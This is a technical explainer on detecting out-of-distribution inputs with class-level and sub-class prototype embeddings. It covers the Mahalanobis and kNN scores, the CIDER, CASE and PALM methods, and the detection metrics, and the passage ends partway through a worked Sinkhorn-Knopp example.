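# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs with Class-Level and Sub-Class Prototypes

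## What it means to detect an unfamiliar input by distance

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model falls outside the classes and conditions of the model's training data. Inputs that fall inside them are in-distribution (ID). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie rather than classify it as a dish. Failing to reject an OOD input is more serious in medicine, where, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out, a diagnostic model without OOD detection will misjudge a disease for which it has no label.

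One family of methods detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring distance. A neural network turns each input into a vector, and reference vectors called prototypes represent the known classes. An input counts as unfamiliar if its vector is far from every prototype. The simplest version uses one prototype per class. Other versions use several per class, one for each cluster of similar examples within it.

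### Why a classifier always produces a label

A standard classifier has a fixed list of labels, and its last step spreads a total probability of 1 over that list. For each label $c$ the network computes a raw number, the logit $\ell_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A classifier without a "none of these" option ranks one of its known labels highest for any input. This does no harm as long as every input belongs to a known class, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. If a food classifier is given a selfie, one might at least hope that it assigns roughly equal probabilities to all its classes.

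A softmax classifier often gives one label a high probability even when the input is unfamiliar. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so a logit that exceeds another by 4 receives about 55 times the probability. The probabilities also depend only on these differences. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the first label a probability of 98%, and so do logits of −4, −8 and −9, so if an unfamiliar input produces weak evidence for every label, the probabilities don't show it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. Real digits still tended to get higher values than noise. A detector that thresholds the largest probability ranked a random real digit above a random noise image 90% of the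 time, and this detector has been the usual baseline ever since.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger statement about networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. For almost any input $x$, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region as $\alpha$ grows. The logits there change at different rates, so the gaps between them widen without limit and the largest probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes only that no two labels share the same linear part within a region. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The paper also proves that radial basis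 function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from stored training points, by contrast give almost equal probabilities far from the data.

Softmax confidence reflects how strongly one known label beats the others. An input can therefore be confidently labeled a truck because it lies far on the "truck" side of the boundary between trucks and cats, even if it is nowhere near the trucks. Measuring distance to the known classes can reveal this, which is the basic reason to use it.

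### From an input to a decision

The vector that a network computes for an input is its embedding. Detectors usually take it from the penultimate layer, just before the logits; in ResNet-18, a common image network, it has 512 numbers. Many methods then divide the embedding $\phi(x)$ by its length:

$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

All embeddings now have length one, so they lie on the unit hypersphere, the many-dimensional counterpart of a globe's surface. The closeness of two embeddings depends only on the angle between them. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, $u \cdot v$, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Straight-line distance ranks vectors by closeness in the same order, because $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v$ for vectors of length one.

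Suppose a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks has one prototype for each class, and it receives an image of a bicycle. The network computes the image's embedding, and the detector finds that its cosine similarity is 0.31 to the cat prototype, 0.28 to the dog prototype and 0.55 to the truck prototype. The detector uses the largest similarity, 0.55, as the score and rejects the image because the score is below the threshold of, say, 0.62. If the score had been at least 0.62, the detector would have accepted the image with the classifier's label. A softmax over the same similarities, each multiplied by 10, would have given the truck class a probability of 86%.

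An engineer can set the threshold using only ID data, without knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The engineer scores a set of familiar inputs and picks the value that accepts a chosen share of them, typically 95%. This fixes only one of the two error rates. The detector will reject about 5% of familiar inputs, but the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts depends on where their embeddings fall.

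### The two standard distance scores

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score. It starts from an ordinary trained classifier and needs two things from the training embeddings: the mean $\mu_c$ of each class, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how widely embeddings scatter around their class means in each direction. The score is

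$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix rescales distance by the normal amount of scatter in each direction, so a displacement counts for more where a class varies little. If training embeddings have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, a displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first and 4 along the second. If each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with this shared covariance, the score equals the log-density of the nearest class, up to constants.

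Real embeddings need not look like that. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on the embeddings of each class and rejected it. Their alternative, the nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, assumes no shape. It stores the length-one embeddings of all training examples, sorts them by distance from the test embedding $z^*$, and uses the distance to the $k$-th in the list:

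$$S(x) = -\,r_k(z^*), \qquad r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a more familiar input, as in the Mahalanobis formula. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one way to set the threshold, which is to compute the $k$-th-neighbour distance for every training embedding and sort the distances in ascending order. With 50,000 embeddings and a tolerated error of 5%, the threshold is the 47,500th distance.

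Using the same CIFAR-10 network for both scores, Sun and colleagues found that an average of 29% of unfamiliar images were wrongly accepted with the kNN score and 38% with the Mahalanobis score. Neither score was better on every dataset. The Mahalanobis score had a much lower error rate than kNN on photographed house numbers (9% against 28%) but a much higher one on photographs of places (84% against 48%). The Mahalanobis score requires storing only ten means and a matrix, while kNN requires storing all 50,000 training embeddings. Using several prototypes per class requires an amount of storage between these two.

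Class means were used to classify inputs well before they were used to reject them in this way. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Distance-Based Image Classification*, assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, using a distance learned from data, so adding a new class only required averaging its images. They also tried several centres per class. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained the embedding itself for this kind of classification. Their method takes the mean embedding of a few labelled examples as the prototype of a class and assigns probabilities in proportion to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the prototype. Both methods were built to classify, and their probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so an input far from every prototype still gets a label. Lee and colleagues kept the class means but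 used the distance itself as the score for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Measuring a detector

Two numbers recur throughout the literature. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold: it equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Here are ten invented scores, six from ID inputs and four from OOD inputs, with the bicycle's 0.55 among them:

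| Score | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

With six ID inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all six, which puts the threshold at 0.62. Two of the four OOD inputs score above it, at 0.81 and 0.66, so FPR95 is 50%. Pairing every ID input with every OOD input gives 24 pairs. The ID input has the higher score in 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%.

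Removing the single ID input at 0.62 raises the threshold to 0.79 and halves FPR95 to 25%, while AUROC rises only to 95%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical familiar inputs, which matters for any class that contains a small, unusual cluster.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, instead counts OOD inputs as the positive cases, so its version of the rate is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, this rate is 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

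The usual test for prototype methods starts from CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. Researchers train the network on the training images, score the test images and set the threshold so that 9,500 of the 10,000 pass. Then they score five other collections: SVHN (photographed house numbers), Places365, LSUN and iSUN (all three scenes) and Textures (surface patterns). Papers report FPR95 and AUROC for each collection and the average of the five. The name LSUN can refer to either of two versions, because researchers fit its large pictures to the small format by cropping or by resizing. Zhang and colleagues excluded a resized version from their benchmark because its images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

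### Kinds of unfamiliarity

None of the five collections looks much like CIFAR-100, whose pictures mostly show single objects and animals. Researchers call such different inputs far-OOD, and inputs that resemble the known classes near-OOD. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which also show everyday objects and animals. Near-OOD inputs can be much harder to detect. Sun and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector wrongly accepted 11% of images on average over the five usual collections, but 39% when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100. A method can therefore have an excellent average on the usual test and still be poor at telling a known animal from an unknown one.

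Studies draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD sets in different ways. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as those that bring only new classes, and far-OOD sets as those that also have an obvious change of style. For the larger ImageNet collection, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder by construction. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured distances between image collections with a separate pre-trained model and put SVHN, LSUN and iSUN in a middle group, with only Places365 and Textures as far. Far-OOD sets are also not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 80% for the softmax baseline on the near-OOD sets and 78%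 on the far-OOD ones.

An input can be unfamiliar because its class is new or because its appearance has changed. A bicycle shown to a system that knows only cars and trucks belongs to a new class, which the field calls a semantic shift. A familiar car photographed at night is a covariate shift, because the image looks different but the correct label is still one the system knows. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, since either can occur without the other. The usual test concerns new classes, and Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still call it a dog. A distance score does not measure the two shifts separately. A blurry dog and a sharp photograph of an unknown animal may lie equally far from the dog prototype, and one threshold must then treat them alike. When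 Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to the in-distribution side of the test, every method they tried performed markedly worse.

Distance-based detection assumes that unfamiliar inputs land away from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped. They also found overlap in networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which must learn many more distinctions. Even a linear classifier trained on both the ID and the OOD embeddings could not cleanly separate the harder sets. They conclude that detection with a classifier trained only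 on ID classes is misconceived. That goes further than the evidence, given how well the same scores do on many other sets. But where two kinds of input share the same embeddings, no choice of prototypes or distance formula can tell them apart, and separating them requires a different embedding. Consistent with this, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that the learned embedding space largely determined how well detection worked across the detectors they compared.

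## One prototype per class: tight classes, far apart

The Mahalanobis and kNN scores work with whatever embedding an ordinary classifier produces. Training can instead aim for an embedding in which distance is a good measure of how familiar an input is. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, short for "compactness and dispersion regularized" learning, for this purpose. CIDER gives each class one prototype and trains the network with two losses. The compactness loss pulls examples toward the prototype of their own class, and the dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.

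Pushing prototypes apart helps if unfamiliar inputs land between the known classes, as Ming and colleagues assume. Their example is a fox shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. Suppose the fox's embedding falls halfway between the two prototypes, and nearly all cats and dogs lie within 35° of their own prototype. If the prototypes are 60° apart, the fox is 30° from each, and the detector accepts it as a cat or a dog. If they are 90° apart, the fox is 45° from each, and the detector rejects it.

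### The model and its two losses

CIDER passes the penultimate-layer output through a small extra network that reduces it to 128 numbers, then scales the result to length one. It models each class with a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, the counterpart on the hypersphere of a round Gaussian cloud:

$$p(z;\mu_c,\kappa) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c \cdot z}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ (also of length one), and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class gathers around its prototype. At $\kappa = 0$, its embeddings are spread evenly over the whole sphere. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal 1. Lu and colleagues trace this model to SIREN, an earlier detector that also represents each class as one vMF cluster. CIDER adds a loss for the distance between prototypes, which SIREN lacks.

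All classes share the same $\kappa$, so $Z_d(\kappa)$ cancels when the model compares them. The probability of a class becomes a softmax over cosine similarities, each divided by a temperature $\tau = 1/\kappa$. The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau}}$$

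Here $N$ is the number of examples, $z_i$ the embedding of example $i$, $c(i)$ its class, and $C$ the number of classes. Suppose a cat image has a similarity of 0.5 to the cat prototype, 0.4 to the dog prototype and 0 to the truck prototype. At CIDER's temperature of 0.1, the cat class gets a probability of 73% and the image adds 0.32 to the sum. If training moves the image to similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the probability rises to 99.3% and the contribution falls to 0.007. The loss falls both when an example approaches its own prototype and when it moves away from the others, so it already separates the classes to some degree.

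The dispersion loss contains only prototypes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log \left( \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\mu_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau} \right)$$

In this formula, $i$ and $j$ both stand for classes. For each class, the loss averages an exponential of its prototype's similarity to every other prototype and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms over all classes. Close pairs dominate because two prototypes with a similarity of 0.5 contribute $e^{5} \approx 148$, while two at a right angle contribute 1. The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$. Ming and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_c$ to 2, which makes the two terms similar in size at the start of training.

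The vMF distribution motivates these losses more than it describes the embeddings they produce. A temperature of 0.1 means $\kappa = 10$, and in 128 dimensions, samples from a vMF distribution with that $\kappa$ have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 to their prototype (roughly 85°). On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle to the prototype of 21° after training. The temperature controls how hard the losses pull on the embeddings, and nobody fits it to their spread.

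### Moving the prototypes and scoring an input

Recomputing every class mean after each training step would be slow, so CIDER keeps a moving average. Whenever an example of class $c$ passes through the network, its embedding shifts the prototype:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) z}{\lVert \alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) z \rVert}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how slowly the prototype moves. Ming and colleagues found that 0.95 works well for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. At 0.5, the latest example supplies about half of the new prototype and the one before it about a quarter, so the prototype reflects only a few recent images.

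Each prototype is a moving average that includes the newest embeddings of its class, and the dispersion loss changes it only by adjusting the network weights that produced those embeddings. Ming and colleagues also tried updating the prototypes directly, as trainable parameters. In three runs of each version on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 5.1 points lower with the moving average and varied less from run to run.

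At test time, CIDER drops the prototypes and uses the kNN score, with $k = 100$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 300$ for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-34 network, its FPR95 averaged 46.9% over the five usual out-of-distribution test sets. The same network and score gave 60.2% when trained with the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls pairs of examples together if they share a label and pushes them apart if they do not. The Mahalanobis score did slightly better than kNN on CIDER's embeddings, at 44.4%, so the improvement comes from the embedding rather than from one particular score.

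### What each loss contributes

Ming and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with the compactness loss alone, the dispersion loss alone, and both together. The compactness loss alone gave an average AUROC of 85.7% and a classification accuracy of 75.2%. Adding the dispersion loss raised AUROC to 87.7% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.4%. The dispersion loss alone gave an AUROC of only 54.1% and an accuracy of 2%, because it does not pull examples toward their own prototypes.

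Ming and colleagues call dispersion "key" to detection, but the 2-point gain is an average of results that varied widely across datasets. AUROC rose from 86% to 96% on LSUN, from 91% to 95% on SVHN and from 87% to 90% on Textures. It fell from 84% to 83% on iSUN and from 80% to 73% on Places365. The Places365 result is probably not due to chance in one training run, since three runs of the full method averaged 73% there, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

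They also measured the embeddings themselves on CIFAR-10. Dispersion is the average angle between the prototypes of different classes, and compactness is the average angle between an example and its own prototype. They define separability as how much farther the average unfamiliar input lies from its nearest prototype than the average familiar input does. The table lists these three measures beside the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score for the same three kinds of training.

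| Training loss | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (ordinary classifier) | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° | 37.9% |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° | 14.6% |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° | 13.0% |

Every column improves from top to bottom, but the improvements are not proportional. Going from cross-entropy to the supervised contrastive loss adds 8° of dispersion and cuts FPR95 by 23 points, while CIDER adds another 12° but cuts FPR95 by less than 2 more points. On Textures, separability grew from 33° to 40° while FPR95 got worse, rising from 9% to 12%. Separability is an average, so a high value does not guarantee a low FPR95, which depends on the extreme cases. These measurements also can't separate the effect of dispersion from that of compactness, because they cover only three kinds of training and the classes grew tighter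 as they moved apart.

### A proof that dispersion lowers the false positive rate

Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a mathematical argument for spreading the classes. It begins with a threshold that keeps the share of wrongly rejected familiar inputs below a chosen $\alpha$:

$$t_\alpha = \mathbb{E}[S] - \frac{\sigma(S)}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

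$\mathbb{E}[S]$ and $\sigma(S)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of familiar inputs. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, so it is very cautious. For $\alpha = 5\%$, it puts the threshold 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, while 1.6 would be enough if the scores followed a normal distribution.

Their theorem states that, with this threshold and any distance-based score, the false positive rate satisfies

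$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{r_n}{r_o}$$

where $r_n$ is the average distance from an example to its class prototype and $r_o$ is the average distance between the prototypes of different classes. The proof treats the accepted region as $C$ balls, one around each prototype, whose radius $R$ grows with $r_n$. It treats the whole embedding space as one large ball whose radius is proportional to $r_o$, and it assumes that unfamiliar inputs thin out as that ball grows. The false positive rate is then a ratio of volumes:

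$$\text{FPR} = \pi\, C \left( \frac{R}{a\, r_o} \right)^{D}$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions, $a$ is an unknown constant, and $\pi$ here is an unknown density of unfamiliar inputs, assumed fixed. The error can't be literally proportional to the ratio because of the exponent. In 128 dimensions, halving the ratio would divide the error by $2^{128}$. At most, the derivation shows that false acceptances decrease as classes become tighter and more widely spaced.

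Even the direction of the effect depends on the assumption that the embedding space grows with the spacing of the prototypes. But Zou and colleagues' embeddings lie on the unit hypersphere, whose size is fixed. *LoFT* (2025), a paper on training with very unequal class sizes, shows that if unfamiliar inputs scatter evenly over such a sphere, the chance that one falls within an angle $\theta$ of a given prototype is at most $e^{-d\cos^2\theta/2}$. This bound depends on the width of the accepted region and not on where the other prototypes are. For $d = 128$ and $\theta = 60°$, it is about one in nine million. Real detectors for CIFAR-100 wrongly accept more than 40% of unfamiliar images, so those images are far from evenly scattered. Whether dispersion helps depends on where the network places unfamiliar images, as in the fox example, and only experiments can settle that.

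An experiment in the paper's appendix tests this directly. The networks differed only in the angle between every pair of CIFAR-100 prototypes, which ranged from 30° to 90.6°, the largest angle possible for 100 classes. The entries are FPR95 in percent.

| Angle | SVHN | LSUN | Places365 | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 21.2 | 54.4 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 46.5 | 55.2 |
| 60° | 21.6 | 36.5 | 80.7 | 59.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
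| 90° | 20.7 | 15.6 | 80.8 | 65.7 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| 90.6° | 18.5 | 14.6 | 84.2 | 67.5 | 32.8 | 43.5 |

The average falls at every step, which is better evidence for dispersion than the theorem is. However, about two thirds of the total improvement comes from LSUN. iSUN does best at 60°, and Places365 does worst at the widest angle. Textures drops 11 points between the last two rows even though the prototypes moved by only 0.6°, so much of that drop is probably variation between training runs.

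### Fixing the prototypes before training

CIDER adjusts its prototypes while the network is still learning, and on CIFAR-10 they ended up 87.5° apart when 96.4° was possible. Zou and colleagues avoid this shortfall by computing the prototypes first and then freezing them. Their target is the arrangement in which every pair has the same cosine similarity:

$$\mu_i \cdot \mu_j = -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

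They derive it from a second theorem, which says that the squared distances between all pairs of prototypes add up to at most $C^2$, and that only equal spacing reaches this maximum. The bound is correct, but other arrangements also reach it. If two of four prototypes are at the north pole and two are at the south pole, four pairs have a squared distance of 4 and two pairs have 0, which also adds up to 16, even though the prototypes at each pole coincide. Equal spacing is still a sensible target because it puts the closest pair as far apart as possible. The average similarity over all pairs can't fall below $-1/(C-1)$, so the similarity of the closest pair is lowest exactly when every pair has that value.

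To reach the target, the method starts from the class means of the network's embeddings before training and minimises what Zou and colleagues call the angular spread loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log \left( \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\left[\mu_i \cdot \mu_j + \frac{1}{C-1}\right]^2 / t} \right)$$

The square measures how far each pair is from the target similarity, and $t$ is a temperature. The loss is zero when every pair has the target similarity and positive otherwise, so a loss of zero means the search has succeeded. Network training then uses the same formula as CIDER's compactness loss, but with the frozen prototypes instead of moving ones.

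Equal spacing between prototypes needs enough dimensions. *Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (2026) gives a minimum of $C-1$ for a similar dispersion loss. The usual 128 dimensions are enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, Zou and colleagues report an FPR95 of 43.52%, against 48.89% for CIDER, a reduction of 5.37 points. Ming and colleagues reported 46.89% for CIDER, their own method, which would make the reduction 3.37 points. Zou and colleagues' method also trained faster, taking 50 seconds per pass through the data instead of 131, because its prototypes need no updating. *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (2022) had already fixed the arrangement of classes in advance. It computes evenly spaced class vectors with a recursive formula and attaches them to a network as one fixed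 matrix, which improved both classification and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### The same aims with Euclidean distance

Feng, Jin and Wang (2024), in *CASE*, pursue compactness and separation with squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. For an embedding $z$ and a class centre $w_j$, both scaled to length one, the compactness loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{-\lVert z - w_y \rVert^2/s}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z - w_j \rVert^2/s}}$$

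The scale $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes it separately for each example. Because all the vectors have length one, the squared distances reduce to cosine similarities, so this is CIDER's compactness loss with a temperature of $s/2$. The separability loss averages $e^{-\lVert w_j - w_k \rVert^2}$ over all pairs of centres. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which minimising the loss would pull the centres together.) This loss also depends only on cosine similarity, but it changes much less steeply than CIDER's, so it concentrates less on the closest pairs.

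CASE differs more in how it places the centres and scores inputs. Gradient descent trains the centres along with the rest of the network. CASE scores inputs with ODIN, an earlier detector that slightly changes the input's pixels and then takes the largest softmax probability at an adjusted temperature. On CIFAR-100, Feng and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 47.3% over nine unfamiliar collections, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary classifier using the same score. Removing the separability loss raised FPR95 to 52.6% and lowered AUROC from 88.7% to 87.7%. As with CIDER, most of the improvement comes from the compactness loss, and the separability loss adds a modest amount.

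Feng and colleagues argue that fixed centres are too rigid because they ignore which classes resemble each other. Evenly spaced centres, for example, put cats as far from dogs as from trucks. CASE, which trains its centres, had an FPR95 5.1 points lower than CESED, an earlier method with fixed, evenly spaced centres. The size of this advantage is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper lists a different CESED result, which would make the difference 12.3 points.

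The three papers disagree about how to place prototypes, and no single ranking fits all their results. Ming and colleagues found moving averages about 5 points better than trained prototypes, Feng and colleagues found trained prototypes at least 5 points better than fixed ones, and Zou and colleagues found fixed prototypes about 5 points better than moving averages. The experiments differ in datasets, scores and other training details, and each group's own method came out ahead, so it remains unclear which of the three methods is best.

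### One point for every class

Evidence from outside these methods also supports tight classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that grouped each class more tightly were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (correlation 0.77) but were worse starting points for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). Tightening a class discards differences between its members, some of which are useful for other tasks.

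Tighter classes do not always improve detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a loss that pulls CIFAR-10 embeddings towards their class centres, and average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7% even though classification improved. Ray attributes the drop to the extra pull narrowing the gaps between classes and distorting the covariance that the Mahalanobis score relies on. The drop is small, and the detector also used some real unfamiliar images in training, so the result is only weak evidence against tightening classes.

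In CIDER, CASE and Zou and colleagues' method, if the prototypes are evenly spaced, the compactness loss for every class is lowest when all its embeddings coincide with its prototype. This is much harder to achieve for the lamps in CIFAR-100, which come in many shapes, than for the oranges, which look much alike. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) argues against giving every class the same number of prototypes because a number that suits a simple class can be too small for a complex one. If training fails to bring two kinds of lamp together, their shared prototype lies between them, and a detector that measures distance to the prototype can rate an unfamiliar object in the gap as more typical than a real lamp.

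## Several prototypes per class: learning the sub-clusters

A sub-class prototype is a vector that represents one kind of example within a class, and those examples form a sub-cluster. If desk lamps and floor lamps each have their own prototype, every real lamp lies close to one prototype, and an unfamiliar object in the gap between the two is far from both. CIFAR-100's labels do not distinguish kinds of lamp, so a method has to find the sub-clusters itself while the network is still learning.

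Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced PALM for this purpose. It gives every class six prototypes by default. Several later detectors reuse its model, its losses and its way of assigning examples to prototypes, including the one in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*

### A mixture of clusters for each class

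PALM uses the same kind of embedding as CIDER, 128 numbers scaled to length one, but replaces the single von Mises-Fisher distribution of each class with a mixture of $K$ of them:

$$p(z_i \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}^{c}\, Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_{c,k} \cdot z_i}$$

Here $\mu_{c,k}$ is the $k$-th prototype of class $c$, and the weight $w_{ik}^{c}$ expresses how far example $i$ belongs to it. All the clusters share one concentration $\kappa$, so $Z_d(\kappa)$ cancels again when the model compares classes. With $\tau = 1/\kappa$, the class probability is

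$$P(c \mid z_i) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_{ik}^{c}\, e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{c,k}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \sum_{k} w_{ik}^{j}\, e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{j,k}/\tau}}$$

With one prototype per class and all weights equal to 1, this is CIDER's softmax. With several, an example can get a high probability by being close to just one prototype of its class. For example, suppose a lamp has a similarity of 0.8 to one lamp prototype and 0.5 to another, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. At PALM's temperature of 0.1, the two terms in the numerator are $0.6\,e^{8} \approx 1789$ and $0.4\,e^{5} \approx 59$, so the nearer prototype contributes 97% of the numerator.

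In an ordinary mixture model, the weights are fixed shares of the class, such as 70% desk lamps and 30% floor lamps. PALM computes separate weights for each training example from its embedding, so the formula for $p(z_i \mid c)$ is not a true probability density. Computing the weights also requires the example's label and other examples of the same class, which a test image doesn't come with. Lu and colleagues score test images by applying the Mahalanobis score to the penultimate-layer embeddings instead of using this formula, so the prototypes affect the embedding only during training.

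### One training step

The prototypes start at random positions. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The network computes embeddings for a batch of training images.
2. For each class, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm divides the images of that class among its six prototypes, which gives every image six weights.
3. PALM keeps the five largest weights of each image and sets the sixth to zero.
4. Each prototype moves slightly toward the images assigned to it.
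5. PALM computes two losses with the updated prototypes, and gradient descent adjusts the network.

### Dividing the images among the prototypes

The obvious way to assign images is to give each one to its nearest prototype. From a random start this can fail, because one prototype may be nearest to all the lamps. It then moves toward them, and the other five never receive an image. PALM avoids this with an assignment step that Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, developed for SwAV, a method for learning image features without labels. The step looks for weights that favour close prototypes, on the condition that every prototype receives the same total weight. For $B$ images and $K$ prototypes of one class, it solves

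$$\max_{W} \; \sum_{k,i} W_{ki}\; \mu_k \cdot z_i \;+\; \varepsilon H(W) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i W_{ki} = \frac{1}{K}, \quad \sum_k W_{ki} = \frac{1}{B}$$

The first sum rewards similarity between images and their prototypes. The entropy $H(W) = -\sum_{k,i} W_{ki} \log W_{ki}$ rewards spreading the weights, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much that counts. The solution always has the form

$$W_{ki} = u_k \, e^{\mu_k \cdot z_i/\varepsilon} \, v_i$$

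with one factor $u_k$ per prototype and one factor $v_i$ per image. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds these factors by rescaling the rows of the matrix to their required sums, then the columns, and repeating.

In an example with two lamps and two prototypes, A and B, lamp 1 has a similarity of 0.84 to A and 0.70 to B. Lamp 2 has a similarity of 0.77 to A and 0.70 to B, so both lamps are closer to A. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the exponential for A is about 16 times the one for B for lamp 1, and about 4 times for lamp 2. The table multiplies all weights by 2 for easier reading, so the weights for each prototype and each lamp should add up to 1.

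| Stage | Lamp 1 to A | Lamp 1 to B | Lamp 2 to A | Lamp 2 to B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
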